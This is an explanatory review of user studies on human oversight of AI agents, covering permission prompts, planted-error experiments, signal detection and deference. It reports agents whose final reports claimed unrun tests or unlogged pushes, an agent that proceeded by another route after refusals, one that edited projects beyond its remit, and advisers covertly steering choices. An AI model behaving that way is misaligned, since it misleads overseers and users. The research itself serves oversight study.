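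Yet participants rated the products highly. Average usability scores for each combination of product and task ranged from 69 to 91 out of 100. The researchers had chosen tasks that the agents could do, and the novelty may have impressed people, but the ratings still show that someone can enjoy using an agent while misreading it. A satisfaction survey alone would have missed most of these problems. However, the study only describes the kinds of mistakes people made, because the researchers didn't measure how accurate participants' mental models were. OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product, so the specific misunderstandings may be out of date.

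### What developers think their agents may do

Experienced users are not always sure what their agents are doing either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run commands on the user's computer. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered detailed questions about permission prompts, in which an agent asks for approval before taking an action.

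Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of the agent's behaviour as partial or absent. In the survey, 73.0% said they understood it fully and only 0.9% said they didn't understand it at all. The samples were different, and ticking a box is easier than explaining oneself to an interviewer, so the gap doesn't show that survey respondents overstated their understanding. However, 62.6% of survey respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed to be doing, so at least 41 of the 115 must have reported both full understanding and doubts. Someone can understand how an agent works and still doubt its reports, but the overlap suggests that many people took "understanding" to mean something less than knowing what the agent had done.

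People judged permission requests by both the type of action and whether it fit the task. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, and 67.3% were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task. More than half (56.1%) would never give an agent full administrative control of the machine. But only 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time, so an approval is weak evidence that someone understood the action.

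Several misunderstandings came from the difference between what an agent could access and what its user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent also changed others, without breaking any access rule. After another interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking and continued in a different way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. "Deny" might mean "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say which they mean. A researcher studying mental models could ask people what they expect an agent to do after a refusal, then refuse a request and see what the agent does.

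### Four forms of oversight

What people need to understand about an agent depends on when they check it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly for professional work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers identified four forms of oversight.

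Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing files it must never delete. To do this well, they have to anticipate what might go wrong. Some spent a lot of time on these settings, while others used the defaults.

Joint planning means agreeing with the agent on what to do before work starts. Developers revised draft plans, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. Their main difficulty was knowing how much to spell out, because the agent's interpretation could leave out details that seemed obvious to them.

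In live monitoring, the developer watches the agent's actions and explanations, and intervenes if necessary. Such monitoring was rare, and most participants never looked for the agent's reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too short to make watching worthwhile. One developer found that correcting the agent halfway through didn't work and that it was better to start again.

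Participants talked most about later review, which covers reading the changes, running tests and asking for fixes. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect an explanation of the code. Others took shortcuts. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. Several relied on the plan to learn what the agent had done, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between".

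The answers fell into these groups partly because the interviewer asked what people did before, during and after a run. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the grouping an organising device, not an exact picture. Live monitoring was rare in their study but may be more common elsewhere. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. Some of the difference may come from wording, since people can step in occasionally without watching continuously. The survey also came a year later and reached different people, and neither study observed anyone at work.

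### How much a small sample can show

A small sample is good at showing that a misunderstanding exists and how it arises. If 10% of users share a particular confusion, the chance that it affects at least one person in a random sample of 17 is

1 − 0.9¹⁷ = 83%

For a confusion that affects only 2% of users, the chance falls to 29%, and an affected participant still has to mention it. One participant who mistakes a request to sign in for a request to do the work is enough to show that the design can mislead people, and their explanation may suggest a fix.

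Small samples are much worse at showing how common a problem is. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 14 of 31 people ran into an operational error. Even if they had been a random sample of users, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 29% to 62%, and they were volunteers from social media and a recruitment site. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked for the researchers' own employer, Microsoft, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss confidential work.

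Interviewers often stop recruiting when new conversations no longer produce new themes. Salerno and colleagues heard few new themes after their 12th interview and none in the last two. This is reasonable evidence that they had covered the range of views among the kind of people they recruited, but not among people outside that group, such as accountants or first-time users. A larger survey narrows the margin of error, but theirs also relied on volunteers and on what people said about themselves. None of these studies can show that a particular feature caused a misunderstanding, because none gave the feature to some users and withheld it from others.

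### Whether an agent's account matches its work

Developers who read the plan instead of the work assume that the agent follows its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, checked this in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, most of them with Claude Code. They compared the agent's stated plan, its final report and the log of its actions. To make the three comparable, they sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading, writing or running a command. They then measured how far the work departed from the plan:

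divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order / all planned steps)

If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits, the divergence is 1/3. Divergence averaged 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of planned steps. These figures are approximate. A language model extracted the plans, and a manual check found that about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the agent's text, which probably inflates the divergence. But any edit could count as the planned edit, even one to the wrong file, which hides some real departures.

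Departing from a plan isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent may learn something while working. Developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. But the plan is still a poor substitute for the log as a record of what the agent did.

The final reports mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions on average, mostly because the reports were short. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all the tests" would count as one action even if it fairly summarised 20 edits. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so even a perfectly honest report of that length would cover only 4/59, or 7%, of the actions.

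False claims matter more than omissions. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. The sample came from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so this isn't the error rate for all reports. There is no reliable overall rate. A language model judged the rest of these harder claims, but it accepted 66 of the 99 that were also checked by hand, compared with the 36 that people accepted, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

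They also found that the further the agent strayed from the plan, the more closely the report resembled the plan relative to the log. This is partly due to the arithmetic. If the log contains every planned step in the right order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so it cannot be closer to the plan. The sessions with the most divergence are more informative because the typical report in them was closer to the abandoned plan than to the log, which the arithmetic doesn't require. A developer who checks such a report against the plan may find that they match and wrongly conclude that all went well.

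A user can therefore read the trace correctly and still be wrong about the agent. Suppose the booking agent reports that it checked the hotel's cancellation terms, but the log shows that it never opened the page. A traveller who believed the report would pass a comprehension test based on it, while one who doubted it would lose a mark. To tell a confusing trace from an inaccurate one, researchers need to compare the user's account with the trace, and the trace with the log. Clearer wording might help a user with a confusing trace, but not one with an inaccurate trace, who needs evidence of the work itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces flag any claimed result that no logged action verified, such as "all tests pass" when the agent ran no tests. Experiments with planted errors could test whether people would then catch more mistakes.

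## Planting errors to see whether people catch them

When users miss an agent's mistake in ordinary use, it leaves no record, so nobody knows how many they miss. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many of those errors people catch, which directly tests whether their oversight is effective. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest planting errors to study language models in particular, because fluent writing makes it hard to tell a polished answer from a correct one.

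### Designing the experiment

A planted error has to be one that an agent might really make and that a user could find from what is on the screen. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether travellers would notice a mistake by an agent that books their hotel for a conference in Lisbon. A hotel in the wrong country would be too easy to notice. If the agent chose a hotel with a fee that appears nowhere in the booking, no traveller could catch it, so the researcher would learn nothing about the travellers who missed it. A stay that starts one night late is about right, because travellers can compare the dates on the confirmation with the conference programme.

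Omissions are also realistic errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's plan for a writing task, such as analysing product reviews. Some plans contained an incorrect step and others lacked a necessary one. A missing step may be harder to notice, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, so differences in the AI's output could not explain why one group caught more errors than another.

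Next, the researcher prepares a correct version of each booking, identical except for the error, and randomly assigns which version each traveller sees. Without the correct versions, a traveller who rejects every booking would look like a perfect checker.

The researcher also hides the purpose of the study, because people who know they are looking for mistakes search harder than they would at home. The researcher might say that the study is about how people plan trips, and explain the planted errors afterwards. This cover story soon stops working, since anyone who catches one planted error will suspect that there are more.

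Researchers have to compromise on how many errors to plant. If half the bookings are wrong, travellers soon learn to expect trouble, but if only one in 20 is wrong, researchers need 2,000 bookings to observe 100 planted errors. Many choose the higher error rate and accept that people are probably more alert than usual.

Finally, the researcher records whether each person caught the error, whether they objected to sound work (a false alarm), how long they took and how confident they were. If people describe problems in their own words, someone has to decide which comments count as catching the error. "The dates look odd" might refer to the planted error or to something else. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), machine-learning researchers, some helped by AI auditing agents, reviewed an agent-written paper with inserted errors. The experimenters needed a separate set of rules for matching the reviewers'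 comments to the errors. It is best to write such rules before reading any comments.

### Why the older measures need a first answer

Before agents, most experiments on reliance studied an AI that gave advice. The participant answered a question, saw the AI's answer, and then answered again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, summarise the results with two ratios:

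relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Someone who always took good advice and always resisted bad advice would score 100% on both measures. In an experiment with 200 people, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice 30% of the time and kept their own correct answers 72% of the time when the advice was wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, the figures were 39% and 69%. The increase in switching was at the edge of statistical significance, and the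 drop in keeping correct answers was well within chance. So the highlighting may have helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably more gullible. Average trust ratings were almost the same in both groups, 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so they would not have shown this possible benefit.

Both ratios ignore cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. In those cases, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice. They therefore need to collect the person's answer before showing the advice, and this has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which did this. The approach in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes that researchers know what the person would have predicted alone.

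When an agent does the whole task, the user usually gives no first answer. The traveller delegated the trip to avoid comparing flights and hotels. A researcher could require the traveller to plan the trip first, but that would use up most of the time the agent was meant to save and leave the traveller knowing the dates and prices far better than an ordinary user. There may also be no single piece of advice to accept or reject. The traveller might keep the flight, change the hotel and ask the agent to look again at the train. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the same difficulty with chatbots, where people adopt parts of an answer and the AI's influence builds up over a conversation.

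A planted-error experiment doesn't need the person's first answer, because the researcher already knows which work is flawed. But it can't show what the person would have done alone. A traveller who approves a hotel booking for the wrong nights may have trusted the agent too readily, or may have misremembered when the conference starts and would have booked the same nights without the agent. Researchers can estimate how often people make the mistake on their own by asking a separate group to do the task without the agent. The method also needs an error to plant, so studies of how agents influence people on open questions use a different design.

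### One dangerous command in a working session

The planted error can be an action that the agent asks permission to take. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), an article by Anthropic, which makes the programming agent, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They coded in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

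Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The company also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which the agent acts without asking the user about each action and a separate AI check blocks actions that look risky. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so if both had reviewed every command, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

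The testers' rate also fell with the length of the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the description of approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), in which people who have to approve many prompts in a row stop paying attention to them. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick approvers from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show each tester the command.

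The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful, so it is hard to know which way the setting affected the result. The 13.6% is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands in large numbers, but it is not an estimate of how often developers do so at work.

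Anthropic used the result to support making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August. The company had an interest in the outcome and chose which comparison to publish, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. The biggest gap is that the article doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which would show how often the testers refused safe commands and how often auto mode blocked them in this experiment. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% but made work impossible. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

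### Telling poor detection from a habit of approving

Someone may miss a dangerous command because they can't tell it from a safe one, or because they approve nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It sorts each decision into one of four outcomes:

| | User stops it | User approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | Hit | Miss |
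| Safe command | False alarm | Correct approval |

From the rates of hits and false alarms, a researcher calculates two numbers:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Since the hit rate in the Claude Code experiment was 13.6% but the false-alarm rate is unknown, the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose testers refused 3% of safe commands, which is close to the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary use. Then z(hits) is −1.10 and z(false alarms) is −1.88, so

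d′ = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

c = −(−1.10 − 1.88) / 2 = 1.49

The first number, d′, measures how well people tell dangerous commands from safe ones. At 0, they would stop both equally often. At 0.78, dangerous commands seem somewhat more suspicious than safe ones on average, but how suspicious the two kinds seem overlaps a great deal. Someone with this ability and no bias toward stopping or allowing commands would stop 65% of dangerous commands and 35% of safe ones.

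The second number, c, measures how strongly people lean towards approving or refusing. It is positive when they lean towards approving, negative when they lean towards refusing, and 0 when they lean neither way. A value of 1.49 is a strong leaning towards approval. That can be sensible when nearly every command is safe and each refusal causes a delay, but it is dangerous when a single bad command can delete a database.

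The value of d′ depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate of 3%. It would be 1.23 at a rate of 1% and only 0.18 at 10%. These figures apply to the testers as a group, because each tester made only one decision about a dangerous command.

The same arithmetic shows why the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret. If testers kept refusing 3% of safe commands, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and they almost lost the ability to tell the commands apart. If their refusals of safe commands also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at 0.93 and c rose from 1.42 to 2.11. In that case, they could tell the commands apart as well as before but had become more willing to approve them. Clearer descriptions of each command might help in the first case, while fewer prompts might do more in the second. To know which happened, the company would need the rate at which testers refused safe commands early and late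 in the session.

### Defects that pass the tests

A permission prompt takes seconds to judge, but most of an agent's work takes longer to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. For each person, the code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it failed visibly, which means that it failed the checks and had a comment that pointed to the problem. The researchers varied the order and warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

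Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They readily noticed the visible failures, but they also needed a passing result before they could move on, so the design gave them little chance to miss one. The rate for silent defects varied greatly from task to task:

| Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merges two classes when one starts as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
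| Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Keeps a machine's first status report, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Uses the wrong request when someone joins a waiting list twice | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The detection rate would have been 63% with only the last two defects and 17% with only the first two. Because the rate depends on which errors the researchers chose, comparing the 39% here with the 13.6% in the Claude Code experiment makes little sense.

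The study separates perceived, behavioural and effective oversight, which shows where the checking went wrong. It measured perceived oversight by asking participants to rate their own confidence and thoroughness. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their thoroughness ratings were more useful, but mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the thoroughness rating was on average 0.93 points higher for the task where they fixed the defect.

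The study measured behavioural oversight from logs of participants' actions, such as rereading the requirements, running the code or questioning the agent. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most of the failures were not due to passivity. But they examined a risk that came from the task's requirements in only 40 tasks, and their checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed it in 26. They also fixed the defect in two other tasks, once through a general check and once by reading the code.

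The refund task shows why so much checking caught so few errors. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was right would not reveal it. A participant had to think of the refund test, run it and understand the result. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't understand it.

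Oversight counted as effective if the participant fixed the defect. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but the longer time includes the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished successful checks from failed ones.

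The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. In between, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Some of the improvement may therefore have come from participants guessing the purpose of the study, and might not carry over to ordinary work.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the counts add up to 13 fixes after a visible failure, whereas the paper's overall rate implies 14, so this result needs to be repeated before anyone designs a product around it. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, which could have been measured, for instance,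 by counting how often participants changed code that already worked.

### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

Researchers can also use mistakes that an agent made on its own. This guarantees that the errors are realistic, but the researchers have to work out the right answers, and they have no identical run without the error for comparison. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that took this approach with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web and shows a trace of its work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

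In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The hardest was working out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Many participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

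The researchers then tried three shorter summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the list. Each summary was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions. Participants' explanations are better evidence of what went wrong, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. An agent can follow reasonable steps and still misread a price, which is easy to overlook in a flowchart that emphasizes the steps.

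For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list and linked each requirement to the evidence in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new display, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The table gives the main results, including counts of wrong answers caught and right answers rejected, which were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

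| | Standard trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 | |
| Mean time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Mean confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

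People caught the same number of errors with the new display as with the old one, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right.

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects on time, accuracy and confidence:

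g = (mean with new display − mean with standard trace) / pooled standard deviation × correction

correction = 1 − 3 / (4 × (n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1)

The pooled standard deviation measures how much individual results vary within the two conditions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results. The correction is there because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For the time taken to catch an error, there were 13 results with each display and the pooled standard deviation was 61.7 seconds:

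g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × (1 − 3/95) = −0.65

The minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whether or not an effect of that size matters in practice.

The 95% interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For time, it runs from a very large saving to a slight delay, so the new display may not save any time. For confidence, it runs from almost no effect to an enormous one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat judgements by the same person as unrelated. The time comparison also covers only errors that people caught, and they may have caught different errors with each display.

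The accuracy result is equally uncertain. A simple experiment would need about 480 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. Having everyone use both displays reduces the number needed, but 12 is still too few. The study therefore doesn't show whether the display improves accuracy.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that confidence rose because the green ticks in the new display reassured people. The display put a tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met, even when the trace was wrong. The researchers prepared the lists and highlights by hand, and software that produced them automatically might add its own mistakes. Participants could use the web freely, and many checked an answer by doing the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so the rate of catching errors outside the study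 may be lower than the 13 out of 24 found here.

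## Measuring deference when there is no single right answer

Researchers can test people with planted errors only when they know which answer is wrong, and many of an agent's choices have no wrong answer. Suppose the booking agent finds two Lisbon hotels within budget, one beside the conference venue and a quieter one 20 minutes away, and recommends the quieter one. Either hotel is a reasonable choice, so a traveller who accepts or overrules the recommendation has neither missed nor caught a mistake. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the usual definitions of overreliance and appropriate reliance assume a correct answer. Without one, researchers can still measure deference, which is how far people adopt the agent's preference.

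Counting how often people choose the hotel an agent prefers doesn't measure deference, because they might have chosen it anyway. Researchers have to change the agent's preference and see whether people's choices change with it.

### Assigning the preference by coin flip

In the hotel example, the researcher flips a coin for each traveller to decide which hotel the agent will favour, and the agent then makes an honest case for that hotel. The coin flip has nothing to do with the traveller's own taste, so people who like quiet hotels end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups' choices must come from the agent's preference. The flip rate measures that difference:

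flip rate = P(choose A when the agent favours A) − P(choose A when the agent favours B)

Suppose 45 of 50 travellers choose the venue hotel when the agent favours it, and 20 of 50 choose it when the agent favours the quiet hotel. The flip rate is 90% − 40%, or 50 percentage points. A flip rate of 0 means the agent's preference made no difference on average, and 100 means everyone followed it.

If the two groups are the same size, the flip rate also gives the share of people who agreed with the agent:

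agreement = ½ × P(choose A when the agent favours A) + ½ × (1 − P(choose A when the agent favours B))

= ½ + ½ × flip rate

A flip rate of 72 points therefore corresponds to 50% + 36%, or 86% agreement. This conversion assumes that the two groups are the same size. If the agent favoured the venue hotel for 80 travellers out of 100, and all 100 chose that hotel regardless, agreement would be 80% but the flip rate would be 0.

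The 86% overstates how many choices the agent decided. Assuming that nobody picks an option just because the agent opposes it, 72% of choices depended on which side the agent took. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent's side by chance. The 72% flip rate compares two agents that push in opposite directions. If people would split evenly with a neutral agent, a push towards either option would change only about 36% of choices.

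### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Herdagdelen and colleagues used this method in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the trial was meant to find out whether experts who give work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The 50 participants practised causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, according to KIberblick's German article on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

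The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend either offering it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Farms had joined voluntarily, so the ones that joined might have been better run to begin with, and an analyst had to decide how to make a fair comparison. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options for each decision:

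| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms the estimate covers | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Offer it to every farm |

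Levels adjustment compares the productivity of the two groups of farms after allowing for known differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed over the same period. Either can be reasonable, depending on what the analyst will assume about the farms.

For each participant, the researchers used a separate coin flip for each of the five decisions to choose the agent's side, which they gave it in hidden instructions. They also instructed the agent to stay honest, not to distort the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's views.

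On the four analytical decisions, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, and the flip rate was 72 points (p < 0.001). Research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家. Neither did self-reported trust in AI, so a trust questionnaire would have been a poor way to find the analysts most likely to defer.

Most of this influence probably involved no argument. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and the researchers think many participants had no opinion yet. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

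Some participants did take a side, however, and they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The agent usually spoke first, so this comparison probably covers a minority of the decisions, but it shows that the agent also influenced people who already had a view.

### From the method to the recommendation

The agent's preference had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, estimated at 17 points, or about 58% agreement (p = 0.069). If the preference made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. This estimate is much less precise because each participant made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of 30 points or more.

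By this stage, participants also had their own estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so the question was probably less open than the earlier ones. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that contradicted their estimate. The effect was 23 points, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

The earlier decisions may have mattered more. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations just from which sides the agent favoured on the four analytical decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This is probably because the choice of method changes the estimate, and the recommendation depends on whether the estimate falls above or below the board's threshold. An agent could therefore influence a recommendation without arguing for it, and a manager who reviewed only the last step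 would see an analyst drawing a sensible conclusion from the numbers.

This analysis was exploratory (the researchers had not committed to it in advance), so it needs repeating on new participants. If they fitted the prediction rule to the same people they tested it on, the 82% figure is probably too high.

Researchers register an analysis plan before collecting data so that they can't later pick whichever analysis gives the best result. KIberblick reports that this team registered its plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which almost any sensible analysis would find. But it is one more reason for caution about the recommendation, where a small change in method could move the result across the threshold.

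### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

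The claim in the title of KIberblick's article, that experts follow the agent without noticing, goes further than the evidence. Someone who has to justify using difference-in-differences will naturally describe its merits and may see no reason to mention who suggested it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Some may have been convinced by the agent's case and knowingly adopted its suggestion. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

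Repeating the agent's argument is also ambiguous evidence of deference, because analysts could have learned the standard reasons for a statistical method from a textbook. A fair test would compare their explanations with those of analysts who chose the same option without an agent. Wording nearly identical to the agent's is harder to explain as coincidence. In either case, a reader would have learned very little from the written justifications about the agent's part in the analysis. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence, and here only the coin flips made that influence measurable.

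### Whether following the agent was a mistake

Deferring to the agent may not have been a mistake for an individual analyst. Both options were defensible, so an analyst with no strong view could accept the agent's suggestion without making the analysis less correct, and could spend the time saved on checking the code. A flip rate of 72 points therefore doesn't mean that 72% of the decisions were bad.

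The agent may also have improved the analyses. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The gap in flaws is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't measure how much the agent helped, because the coin flips decided only which side the agent took. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, so the people who worked without it were a separate group and may have been less skilled or less motivated. IT之家 doesn't give the size of that group, so 55% could mean 6 people out of 11.

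*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* found less favourable results for delegation. In the study, 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker skills may explain both the heavier delegation and the mistakes. The two findings can both be true, since working with an agent may be better than working without one even if heavy delegation is worse than careful use.

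People are also willing to follow bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most people still called these advisers helpful. The sizes of these effects can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the people, tasks and measures were different and these advisers were set up to mislead. But the experiment weakens the argument that people follow an AI only when its advice is sound.

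The stronger objection to deference is that many analysts may defer to the same agent. In a check without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Suppose ten teams evaluate the same service with the same agent and all reach the same conclusion. A policymaker would normally treat ten matching results as much better evidence than one, but if the teams deferred to the agent, the results would mostly repeat one set of assumptions. A conventional search for errors would not find the problem, because no individual team would have done anything wrong.

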